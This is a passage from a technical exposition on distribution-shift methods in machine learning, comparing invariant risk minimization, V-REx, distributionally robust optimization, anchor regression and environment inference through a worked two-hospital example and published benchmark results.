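Subtracting the equation for a = 0.5 from the one for a = 1 gives bc + 1.5c² = c, so either c = 0 or b = 1 − 1.5c. Substituting these back leaves three solutions: 0, S and (2/3)V.

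V passes because the best prediction from V alone is 2a/(2a² + 1) times V, and this factor is 2/3 at both hospitals. V also satisfies the constraint in the original two-level problem, since the expected value of Y given V is the same in both training environments, so the simplified penalty isn't the cause. Minimizing the loss doesn't rule out V either, because S has an error of 1 at both hospitals and (2/3)V has errors of 0.67 and 1.33, which also average 1. At a = −1, the error of (2/3)V is 6, compared with 2.89 for the ERM fit to the pooled data.

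For any two values of a that differ and don't add up to zero, the condition accepts exactly one predictor that uses V, and its average error is always 1. With a = 1 and a = 2, for example, that predictor is 0.5V − 0.5S. Adding a third hospital with a different value of a rules that predictor out, so only 0 and S satisfy all three equations.

### Penalizing unequal risks

Krueger and colleagues proposed V-REx in 2020. According to Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, it penalizes the variance of the risks. With β as the weight of the penalty, an analyst would minimize

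average of Rₑ + β · variance of Rₑ,

where both are taken over the training environments. Another group proposed the same penalty with the square root of the variance. The idea is that a predictor which relies on an unstable feature should do better in some environments than in others.

In the case above, V-REx separates S from (2/3)V, whose errors of 0.67 and 1.33 have a variance of 0.11. But equal errors don't guarantee that a predictor is stable:

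| Predictor | Error at a = 1 | Error at a = 0.5 | Error at a = −1 | Zero IRM penalty | Zero V-REx penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on pooled data: 0.67S + 0.44V | 0.52 | 0.81 | 2.89 | No | No |
| S | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.67V | 0.67 | 1.33 | 6 | Yes | No |
| S + 0.67V | 1 | 1 | 3.67 | No | Yes |
| Always 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

In S + 0.67V, the weight on V is too large for one hospital, while the other hospital has more noise, and the two effects balance exactly. V-REx scores this predictor and S equally, because both have a penalty of zero and an average error of 1.

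With a = 1 and a = 2, V-REx would select the wrong predictor. The fit 0.5S + 0.5V has an error of 0.5 at both hospitals, so it has no penalty and half the error of S, but its error at a = −1 is 3.5. It fails IRM's condition because the best weights at a = 2 are 0.2 and 0.4. Combining the two penalties would leave S and the constant 0 as the only predictors with no penalty in this example, even with two hospitals. Three different values of a are enough for V-REx alone, because the error of any predictor that uses V is a quadratic function of a and can't take the same value three times.

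Like invariant causal prediction, V-REx has difficulty with unequal noise. If the noise in Y had variance 1 at one hospital and 2 at the other, S would have errors of 1 and 2, and V-REx would penalize S for the difference. IRM would not, which may matter in medicine, where some hospitals treat patients whose outcomes are harder to predict.

### How many environments are needed

A third hospital is enough in the example because only one number, a, changes. More unstable features generally require more environments. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear representations that takes more than

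d − r + d/r

sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of features and r is the rank of the representation, or roughly how many separate combinations of the features it keeps. With 100 features and a rank of 50, that means more than 52 environments. They called this pessimistic, since two or three had been enough in their experiments, and left the non-linear case for later work.

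Rosenfeld and colleagues found a sharper limit in a model of classification. The label is +1 or −1. The stable features are normally distributed around a mean that depends only on the label, while the means of the unstable features also depend on the environment. The number of unstable features turns out to be decisive:

- With more training environments than unstable features, every linear solution that satisfies IRM's constraint and isn't constant uses only stable features, apart from degenerate cases.
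- With no more environments than unstable features, some linear solution satisfies the constraint, uses unstable features and has a lower training loss than the best stable predictor. This requires the environments' means to be linearly independent, so that none is a combination of the others.

IRM prefers the solution with the lower loss, so in the second case even perfect optimization gives the wrong predictor.

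For example, suppose that two blood markers average 1 and 2 among ill patients at one hospital and 2 and 1 at another. Among healthy patients the averages have the opposite signs, and the variance is the same everywhere. Each marker's link to the illness differs between the hospitals, but their sum averages 3 among ill patients at both, so a model can use the sum without any penalty. At a third hospital, where both markers average −1 among ill patients, that model would tend to classify ill patients as healthy. With hundreds of unstable features and ten hospitals, there are many such combinations. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor built only from unstable features can even beat the best stable predictor in training environments where the combination is informative enough.

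The exact threshold is specific to their model. The two-feature example has only one unstable feature, but two hospitals are still too few because the outcome is continuous and S and V can offset each other. Kamath and colleagues show that far fewer environments can also be enough. If the features and outcome take finitely many values and the joint distribution is an analytic function of some underlying parameter, then almost any two environments are enough to find everything that is invariant under the full two-level problem. Being analytic is a strong form of smoothness, which rules out a relation that holds over part of the parameter's range and then changes direction. An analyst rarely knows whether this condition holds for the hospitals where the model will be used.

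### Low penalties without invariance

Non-linear models are harder to constrain, because they can behave differently in different parts of the data. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a predictor in three steps:

1. Draw a ball around the average unstable features of each class in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all the cases there.
2. Inside the balls, predict from the stable features only.
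3. Outside the balls, predict from all the features, as ERM would.

This predictor matches the best stable one on almost all the training data. Its IRM penalty comes only from the few cases outside the balls and shrinks exponentially as the number of unstable features grows. With many such features, telling the two predictors apart would take an exponentially large sample. But if a new environment's unstable features are far enough from those seen in training, almost all its cases fall outside the balls, where the predictor behaves like ERM. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough, it can get about 97.5% of cases wrong.

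Adding training environments until the balls cover all the places where new cases might fall would prevent this, but ERM should then do about as well. Rosenfeld and colleagues say the same argument applies to V-REx and similar penalties. However, the theorem shows that a bad predictor with a tiny penalty exists, not that training a neural network will find it. The network would have to learn to switch rules in regions where it has almost no training data. The theorem is a stronger objection to using the penalty as evidence than to training with it, because a low value doesn't show that the network will ignore unstable features elsewhere.

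In a version of Colored MNIST reduced to two features, Kamath and colleagues found a failure that requires no unusual regions. Y is +1 or −1. The digit, X₁, has the opposite sign to Y in 10% of cases in every environment. The color, X₂, has the opposite sign to Y in 20% of cases in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The table gives errors as half the mean squared error with unlimited data. "Simplified IRM" is the limit of IRMv1 in which the penalty must be exactly zero.

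| Predictor | Training, 20% wrong | Training, 25% wrong | Test, 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full two-level IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Simplified IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Simplified IRM depends on color more than ERM does, so the penalty has made the predictor less stable. It predicts about 0.96 when both features are positive and 0.29 when only the digit feature is. In the first training environment, the true averages of Y in those cases are 0.95 and 0.38. The predictions are slightly too high in the common case and much too low in the rarer one, and the errors cancel in the condition E[(Φ − Y)Φ] = 0. They also cancel in the second environment, where the true averages are 0.93 and 0.50. The penalty is zero because multiplying all the predictions by the same number can't reduce the loss in either environment. The full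 problem rules out this predictor because a more flexible final step could correct the two cases separately.

More training environments don't help if the color is wrong less than 28% of the time in each of them, because the same predictor still has the lowest loss of those that satisfy the condition. A larger λ increases the dependence on color. The failure was milder in experiments with real networks on colored digits, where IRMv1 did about as well as ERM instead of worse, perhaps because the networks didn't reach the exact optimum. IRMv1 did worse relative to ERM when the network processed the digit and the color separately, which is closer to the two-feature setup.

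V-REx would help here because the simplified predictor's loss differs between the two training environments, while the stable predictor's loss doesn't. But the difference is less than 0.02, so the penalty would need a large weight, and random variation in a small sample could easily hide the difference.

IRM is also sensitive to sampling error. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which simplified IRM finds the stable predictor, then changed their probabilities by 0.005 or less to imitate the variation between samples. The only predictor that still met the IRM condition exactly was the constant 0. A very large λ can therefore produce a model that always predicts 0, while a small one leaves the model close to ERM. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose a value in between.

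Even a predictor that satisfies the full constraint can be the wrong choice. In another example from the same paper, two features are each invariant on their own but can't be used together. One has a loss of 0.47 everywhere. The other has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between −1/6 and 1/3 from one environment to the next. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses the second feature, although the first has the lower worst-case loss. The difference is at most 0.03, so this matters much less than relying on color.

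### Repairs and recent results

Some proposed repairs relax the constraint, and others replace it. Kamath and colleagues mention a version of simplified IRM whose conditions need only hold approximately, with bounds on how much data it needs. This addresses the sampling problem but not the cancelling errors, which satisfy the conditions exactly. Arjovsky and colleagues had already suggested a non-linear final step, which would catch those errors but makes the two-level problem harder again. It still wouldn't reject (2/3)V in the two-hospital case, because the expected value of Y given V is the same in both hospitals.

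Later variants include *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which turns the training problem into a game, and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), which takes a causal approach to non-linear relations. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025), which applies IRM to learning representations without labels, cites three more variants, based on an information bottleneck (a limit on how much the representation can keep), Bayesian methods, and Pareto optimization (a way to balance competing objectives). None of them can solve the basic problem of too few environments without further assumptions. If the data from two training hospitals are compatible with both S and some combination that includes V, those data alone give no reason to prefer S.

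*On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows that requiring a shared optimum can fail in other training methods too. It studies a method that trains a network to represent each class compactly and keep the classes apart, and adds an IRM-style constraint that the same coding rule must be optimal in every training environment. In the paper's example, one feature always gives the correct label, and another agrees with the label nearly always in training. A representation that uses only the second feature satisfies the constraint exactly and comes arbitrarily close to the best possible value of the objective, but gets almost every case wrong when the correlation reverses. The result shows that requiring the same optimum everywhere protects against a changing relation to Y only if the optimum concerns the prediction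 of Y. Here the constraint applies to the coding rule instead, so the theorem isn't a new failure of IRM itself.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, question whether one kind of invariance can suit every problem. They consider three conditions on a representation:

- Its distribution given Y is the same in every environment. This suits features that Y influences.
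- The distribution of Y given the representation is the same in every environment, which is close to IRM's condition. This suits features that influence Y and share a hidden cause with other features.
- Its overall distribution is the same in every environment. This suits some cases where a hidden cause affects both Y and the features.

Enforcing the wrong condition can throw away useful features, as it can with the conditions of Veitch and colleagues. The hospital with a = 1 and Var(S) = 1 and the one with a = 2 and Var(S) = 4 have the same distribution of Y given S, but different distributions of S given Y. Among patients with severity Y, the average of S is 0.5Y at the first hospital and 0.8Y at the second. No linear combination of S and V has the same distribution given Y at both hospitals, so strictly enforcing the first condition would mean discarding both features.

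Behnam and Wang measure how strongly a representation violates each condition and give the most weight to the one it can satisfy while still predicting well. This works only if the training environments differ in enough ways to tell the conditions apart. They report that the method recovers the true structure in simulations and, on Colored MNIST, beats methods that use a fixed condition. The simulations are better evidence that the method can identify the right condition, because on Colored MNIST a representation that uses only the digit satisfies all three. The digits, the labels and the relation between them stay the same across environments. Arjovsky and colleagues noted in 2019 that a method enforcing the first condition could in principle solve that task as well as IRM does.

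## Training for the worst case within a stated range

Two training hospitals can leave an analyst unable to tell S from a predictor that uses V. The analyst may still know something about how far a can move, for example that doctors everywhere order more follow-up for sicker patients, though some order less than others. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) uses this kind of knowledge. The analyst states a set 𝒬 of distributions that the predictor may face, and training looks for the predictor f with the lowest worst-case risk:

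min over f of max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[loss(Y, f(X))].

If 𝒬 contains only the training distribution, this is ERM. At the other extreme, 𝒬 contains interventions of every size on the features, and the solution in a linear causal model is the causal predictor, as Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues explain in *Anchor regression* (2018). Most applications lie between the two.

### How the range decides whether to use V

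Suppose that a lies between 0.5 and 1.5. For fixed weights, the error is a convex function of a, so it is largest at one end of the range. The best predictor at a = 0.5 is 0.8S + 0.4V, which has an error of 0.8 there and 0.48 at a = 1.5. Its worst error is therefore 0.8, and no predictor has a lower worst error, because none has an error below 0.8 at a = 0.5. The ERM fit from a = 1 has a worst error of 0.875, and S alone has an error of 1. At the training hospital, the error of 0.8S + 0.4V is 0.56, slightly higher than the ERM fit's 0.5.

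More generally, let m be the smallest a in the range, and suppose it is positive. The best worst-case predictor is then

(S + mV)/(1 + m²), with a worst error of 1/(1 + m²),

provided that the largest a is at most m + 1/m, which is 2.5 when m = 0.5.

| Stated range of a | Best worst-case predictor | Its worst error | Worst error of the ERM fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.50S + 0.50V | 0.50 | 0.50 |
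| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.55S + 0.50V | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.80S + 0.40V | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.96S + 0.19V | 0.96 | 1.22 |
| 0 to 2 | S | 1 | 1.50 |
| −1 to 3 | S | 1 | 3.50 |

If the range includes a = 0, V is pure noise at one of the possible hospitals. No predictor can have an error below 1 there, so none does better in the worst case than one that uses S alone. Whether V is worth using therefore depends on the stated range. If that range is too narrow, the predictor can have a large error at a hospital outside it. For example, the predictor chosen for 0.5 to 1.5 has an error of 2.48 at a = −1.

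A single extreme hospital can also determine the whole solution. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes an alternative, quantile risk minimization, which minimizes the error that a chosen share of environments will stay below. Suppose a is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Protecting every hospital means using S alone, with an error of 1. Protecting only the three-quarters where a is at least 0.5 allows 0.8S + 0.4V, which has an error of at most 0.8 in those hospitals.

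Kostin and colleagues point out that worst-case training is also less attractive once the analyst has labelled data from the new environment. If those data show that a = 1.5, the best predictor has an error of 0.31, while the one trained to guard against a = 0.5 has an error of 0.48.

### A ball around the training distribution

An analyst who can't say what will change may instead assume a limit on how much the distribution changes overall. The set 𝒬 is then a ball containing every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. A common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is based on how much more or less likely each case becomes.

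Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* that the size of the ball is hard to choose. A ball large enough to include the relevant shifts may also include changes that could never happen, while a smaller one may leave out relevant shifts.

In the two-feature example, this problem is serious enough that training for the worst case in the ball returns the ERM fit. A hospital's divergence from the training hospital is (a − 1)², so a ball of radius 0.25 includes every hospital with a between 0.5 and 1.5. But it also includes distributions in which the cases that a model predicts badly are simply more common. These distributions are the worst case for every linear predictor. Because all the errors are normally distributed, the worst case multiplies each predictor's training error by the same factor, about 2.36, so the predictor with the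 lowest training error also has the lowest worst-case error. A radius of 4, large enough to include a = −1, raises the factor to about 11.4 but gives the same predictor.

With other data or models, a ball can change the predictor, though not always in a useful direction. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe a different set, in which each feature gains independent measurement error with variance up to γ. The worst-case risk is then the training error plus γ times the sum of the squared weights, which is the quantity ridge regression minimizes. In the example with γ = 1, minimizing it gives the predictor 0.29S + 0.43V. Ridge regression reduces the weight on S more than the weight on V because V is the better single predictor in training.

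### Known groups

Group DRO uses a set with fewer possibilities. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assume that the training data consist of m known groups and that any new environment is a mixture of the same groups in different proportions. The expected loss in a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The problem becomes

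min over f of max over groups g of E_g[loss(Y, f(X))].

Training for the worst case suits problems where the proportions of groups in the data depend on common practice. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by which medical tests they had, because the tests that doctors order may change over time.

Training keeps a weight q_g for each group, starts with equal weights, and repeats three steps:

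1. Pick a group at random and draw a case from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on that case, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and η = 0.1. If the losses didn't change, the second group would have 88% of the weight after 20 draws from each. In practice, its loss falls as training gives it more weight, and the weights shift again.

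If the groups are hospitals with a = 0.5 and a = 1.5, Group DRO returns 0.8S + 0.4V. With a = 1 and a = 2, it returns 0.5S + 0.5V, the same predictor as V-REx, which fails at a = −1. The guarantee covers only mixtures of the groups in the training data.

Sagawa and colleagues built the best-known test, Waterbirds, by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The four combinations of bird and background are the groups, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. The CelebA task is to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, and blond men are the smallest group. The MultiNLI task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are common in contradictions. The table compares ERM, Group DRO, and training that samples from each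 group equally often.

| Data | Worst-group accuracy: ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO | Average accuracy: ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Equal sampling alone produced most of the gain on the two image tasks, but it didn't help on MultiNLI, where the groups differ more in how hard they are to fit. When the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, some fixed set of group weights gives the same solution as DRO. For the groups at a = 0.5 and a = 1.5, for example, that set puts all the weight on a = 0.5. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so such weights may not exist for them.

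### Small groups and missing labels

Large networks can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves Group DRO nothing to correct. With ordinary settings, both ERM and Group DRO fitted the CelebA training data almost perfectly but were 41.1% accurate on the worst group in testing. Their results on MultiNLI were also nearly the same. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly, although Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%.

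A much stronger penalty on large network weights kept the two methods from fitting the training data perfectly, and their trade-offs then differed. On Waterbirds, worst-group test accuracy was 84.6% with Group DRO and only 21.3% with ERM, which traded accuracy on the rare groups for a better fit to the common ones. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

Even with the penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the size of the group. With C = 2, the best value they found for Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,500, so training gives more weight to the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to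 93.7%. With C = 4, the small groups did better but the larger ones did worse.

All of this requires a group label for every training case, and the researchers also used group labels in the validation data to choose their settings. Alternatives that take less computation, such as retraining only a network's last layer on balanced groups, usually need these labels too. An analyst who doesn't suspect that the background matters won't record it. Group-conditional DRO, which *DeconDTN-Toolkit* also describes, addresses imperfect labels by letting the weights of individual cases vary within each group.

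The cases within a group can also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up the minority group in Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell notably. In a similar test on CelebA, the accuracy of one strong competitor fell by about 34.7%. The paper's own method, which allows for shifts both between and within groups, kept its accuracy high. A good score on the original Waterbirds test is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on new kinds of waterbird.

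Group DRO is also used to train language models. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups questions by how often the current model solves them and updates the groups during training, so it needs no fixed group labels. This protects against a harder mix of questions, but not against unfamiliar kinds of questions.

### Shifts along observed directions

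Anchor regression takes the direction of possible shifts from the training data and asks the analyst only for their size. It requires an anchor A, a variable such as the hospital or the year that affects the other variables but isn't affected by them. For a linear predictor, let r be the prediction error and r_A the part of it that a linear regression on A can predict. If A identifies the hospital, r_A is the average error at each hospital. Anchor regression minimizes

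E[(r − r_A)²] + γ·E[r_A²].

The number γ sets how much differences between hospitals count:

- At γ = 0 they don't count at all, which is the same as adjusting every variable for A ("partialling out").
- At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares.
- As γ grows without limit, the method approaches instrumental variables regression, which uses only the variation that comes from A. This recovers the causal effect if A influences Y only through the features and has no link to hidden causes of Y.

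In a linear causal model with fixed coefficients, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the quantity above equals the largest expected squared error over a set of shifts. Each shift v adds fixed amounts to the variables, and the set contains every v for which

vvᵀ ⪯ γ·M·E[AAᵀ]·Mᵀ,

where M describes how strongly A moves each variable. The symbol ⪯ means that the left side is no larger than the right in any direction. The shifts can therefore be up to √γ times as strong as those that A typically produces in training, but only in the same directions.

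Suppose that a stays at 1, but hospitals differ in how much follow-up they order for everyone, so that V = Y + d + η. The training hospitals have d = 1 and d = −1. Anchor regression then gives V the weight 1/(2 + γ) and S the rest.

| γ | Predictor | Error at d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (partialling out) | 0.50S + 0.50V | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| 1 (least squares) | 0.67S + 0.33V | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
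| 4 | 0.83S + 0.17V | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| No limit | S | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With γ = 4, the predictor has the lowest possible worst-case error for shifts of up to 2, which is twice the size seen in training. It still does better than S alone at d = 3, where its error is 0.97, but not at d = 4.

The guarantee doesn't cover a change in the coefficient a. In the original example, every variable averages zero at every hospital, so every linear predictor's average error there is also zero. The term with γ vanishes, and anchor regression returns the pooled least-squares fit for any γ. The method works only if hospitals differ in their averages and those differences reveal the unstable feature.

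The anchor may also influence Y directly or act on a hidden cause. Anchor regression then no longer recovers the causal effect, but it still protects against the kinds of shift the anchor produces. In one of the paper's examples, the shift affects a hidden cause of both X and Y. At every size of shift, predicting from the true causal effect of X did worse than partialling out, least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5.

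### When the training data only partly determine the worst case

The next hospital may also differ from the training hospitals in a direction in which they never differed from one another. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study what any method can achieve in that situation. The training data are then compatible with several causal models, which can imply different errors in the new environment. The paper defines the worst-case robust risk as the largest error over all compatible models and all allowed shifts.

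Suppose a = 1 at two training hospitals, and S, V and Y all average 1 higher at the second than at the first. The records fit the usual model, Y = S + ε. But a model in which Y depends directly on V, with noise correlated with V, and S has no effect of its own fits them equally well.

If S averages 1 higher at a new hospital than at the first and V averages 1 lower, the usual model predicts that Y will average 1 higher, while the other model predicts that it will average 1 lower. The table gives the mean squared errors at the new hospital.

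| Predictor | If Y depends on S | If Y depends on V | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| V | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5S + 0.5V | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

No predictor can guarantee an error below 1.5. S is the safe choice only if the analyst knows from another source that doctors order follow-up in response to severity. Without that knowledge, relying on S alone is as risky as relying on V alone.

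For linear models with shifts of this kind, Kostin and colleagues derive the worst-case robust risk as the sum of three terms:

- the error in an unshifted reference environment,
- a penalty for shifts in the directions seen in training, as in anchor regression, and
- γ′(C + w)², for shifts in new directions.

Here γ′ bounds the squared size of the new shifts, w is the size of the predictor's weights along the new directions, and C is the largest possible size of the true coefficients that the training data leave undetermined. The analyst must supply a bound on the true coefficients, because without one the worst case would be infinite. In the table, γ′ = 2 and C² = 0.5, so the even split, with w = 0, has a risk of 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5.

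When the new shifts are large enough, the best predictor has w = 0, so it ignores the features along the new directions. Its error still grows in proportion to γ′, because the true coefficients remain unknown. Anchor regression and least squares usually keep some weight there, so their errors grow faster. If all the shifts are in new directions, the errors of these two methods grow at the same rate, which may help explain why robust methods often do no better than ERM in practice.

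Kostin and colleagues tested this on gene activity in single cells. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from that of the three genes most correlated with it. The training data came from ordinary cells and cells in which one of those three genes had been suppressed. When the test cells had the same gene suppressed, the best predictors were anchor regression and DRIG, a related method that also uses differences in variance between environments. When the test data included cells with a different gene suppressed, both did worse than least squares. The predictor built for the worst-case robust risk then did best, and its lead grew with the share of such cells.

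### More training environments, or stronger assumptions

Yang and colleagues tested similar methods on ten genes, predicting one from the other nine. Their own method needs only one environment, but it assumes that the noise in Y is independent of the causal prediction. Under this assumption, the causal predictor's average squared error is the same at every predicted value, so training penalizes predictors whose average squared error varies with the predicted value. In a simulation with one cause and one effect of Y, ERM's error rose from 2.86 to 9.17 when the effect's link to Y reversed, while the new method's error stayed at about 4.0.

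That simulation had to use noise that wasn't normally distributed. In the two-feature example, where all the noise is normal, 0.5S + 0.5V satisfies the condition as well as S does, so the method can't reject V.

The gene data came from ordinary cells and up to ten training environments, each with a different gene suppressed. The table gives the largest error over 50 test environments in which other genes were suppressed, averaged over 20 random draws of the training data.

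| Training environments with a suppressed gene | Least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | New method | DRIG and new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | Not applicable | Same as least squares | 0.74 | Same as new method |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Least squares improved considerably as the number of environments grew, and with ten it came close to anchor regression. DRIG improved even more, while the new method barely improved. The new method's assumption was most useful when there were few environments.

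These are best-case figures, because Yang and colleagues chose each method's settings by its error in the test environments. They also tested on the 50 environments where least squares trained on ordinary cells did worst, which may exaggerate the advantage over least squares. When the training data included no cells with suppressed genes, the new method always did best with the largest penalty they tried. They have no rule for choosing the penalty from the training data, a problem they compare to choosing the radius of a ball.

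## Training when environments are mixed and unlabelled

Many datasets combine records from several sources without labelling the source of each record. Suppose 90% of the patients in a file come from a hospital with a = 1 and 10% from one with a = −1, but the file has no column for the hospital. ERM then fits 0.73S + 0.34V, which has an error of 2.28 at a = −1, compared with 1 for S alone. To see that the slope of Y on V changes sign between the hospitals, an analyst first has to find a useful way to split the records, which a hospital column would have provided.

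### Splitting the data by a model's mistakes

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use an ordinary model's mistakes to find the split. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model Φ on the pooled data, usually by ERM.
2. Keep Φ fixed and give each case i a probability qᵢ(e) of belonging to environment e. Choose these probabilities to make the IRM penalty as large as possible, which means maximizing the size of the derivative of (1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ(e)·loss(w·Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ) with respect to w at w = 1.
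3. Train a new model from scratch with IRM or Group DRO, using the inferred groups as environments.

In the pooled training data of Colored MNIST, color matches the label in 85% of images and the digit's shape matches it in 75%. If the reference model relies on color, the split that most violates invariance separates the images whose color matches the label from the rest. Color then matches the label in all of the first group and none of the second. Shape still matches it in 75% of each group, so IRM discards color and keeps shape.

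The original environments differ much less, since color matches the label for 80% of the examples in one and 90% in the other. This probably explains why EIIL reached 68.4% accuracy in the test environment, slightly more than IRM with the true environment labels (65.5%) and far more than ERM (13.8%). But Creager and colleagues reused IRM's published settings, which Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen using the test environment.

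On Waterbirds, EIIL followed by Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for Group DRO with the true groups. The split worked better when Creager and colleagues stopped training the reference model early, probably because networks learn easy features such as the background first. In a test on toxic online comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% with the true groups. They tuned the methods in that test by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so they still needed group labels for that data.

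### Alternating between clusters and features

EIIL splits the data only once, so a poor reference model can spoil everything that follows. Heterogeneous risk minimization (HRM), from Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, revises the split as it learns which features are stable. It assumes that each column of the data is either stable or unstable. It starts by treating every feature as unstable, then repeats three steps:

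1. Fit several regressions of Y on the features currently treated as unstable. Assign each case to these regressions with probabilities that depend on how well each one predicts its outcome.
2. Use the resulting clusters as environments, and select features that predict Y well and in the same way in all of them.
3. Treat the remaining features as unstable and return to the first step.

HRM therefore groups cases by which relation between the unstable features and Y fits them, whereas EIIL groups them by the reference model's errors. In the mixed hospital file, once HRM treats only V as unstable, the two regressions can approach 0.67V and −0.67V. A patient with V = 3 and Y = 2 then almost certainly belongs to the first cluster, and one with V = 3 and Y = −2 to the second. When V is close to 0, both regressions predict about the same outcome, so it is hard to tell which source the case came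 from. If the regressions are right, the slope of Y on S is still 1 in both clusters, and HRM can keep S.

In one simulation, 95% of the training cases came from an environment with a strong spurious correlation and 5% from one with a weak correlation in the opposite direction. The largest error over ten test environments was 0.61 for both ERM and EIIL, 0.58 for HRM after a single round, and 0.47 for the full HRM. IRM with the true environment labels also had a largest error of 0.47.

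Inferred environments can be more useful than recorded ones. Liu and colleagues give an example with photographs of cats and dogs from two recorded environments. In both, 90% of cats are in water and 90% of dogs are on grass. The photographer's signature is also correlated with the animal, but the correlation reverses between the environments. Comparing the recorded environments shows that the signature is unstable, but not that the background is. Splitting each environment into common and rare combinations of animal and background would show that both are unstable.

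HRM can't select stable columns if every column mixes stable and unstable information, as pixels do. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) therefore applies the same alternation to features derived from a neural network, which describe how its output responds to small changes in its parameters. On a version of Colored MNIST where a stable model could reach at most 80% accuracy, the new method reached 64.8% in the test environment, compared with 28.2% for HRM, 54.2% for EIIL and 46.8% for IRM with environment labels. Liu, Hu and colleagues did not use the test environment to choose the settings. The clustering is not strictly guaranteed to converge, and it converged slowly when the chosen number of clusters was far from the true one.

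### Two worlds with the same pooled data

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that pooled features and outcomes alone can't determine which features are stable. Its example has a binary outcome and two binary features, X₁ and X₂. The table shows how often each feature matches the outcome in two possible worlds, with training data drawn equally from two environments. The last column shows a new environment in which the unstable feature's relationship with the outcome has mostly reversed.

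| World and feature | First environment | Second environment | Pooled | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: X₁ (stable) | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| A: X₂ | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| B: X₁ | 80% | 70% | 75% | 10% |
| B: X₂ (stable) | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

In both worlds, whether one feature matches the outcome is independent of whether the other does, so the pooled data are identical. Both features match in 63.75% of cases, for example, and neither does in 3.75%. Any training rule must therefore treat the two worlds alike. A model that follows X₁ is 75% accurate in the new environment of world A but only 10% accurate in that of world B. A model that follows X₂ is 10% accurate in world A's new environment and 85% accurate in world B's.

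The general proof constructs a second world for any pooled distribution in which some unstable features are related to Y. With one stable feature, the construction works as follows:

1. Draw the unstable features first, from their pooled distribution.
2. Draw Y from its distribution given those features, so that they now act as its causes.
3. Draw the original stable feature from its distribution given Y and the others.

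Multiplying these three distributions gives back the original joint distribution, but the stable and unstable features have swapped roles. In the two-feature example with a = 1, the second world has V with variance 3, Y = (2/3)V plus noise, and S = Y/2 plus noise. An analyst can't rule this world out with any number of records, but can if they know that the hospital calculated the risk score before admission and that doctors ordered follow-up afterwards.

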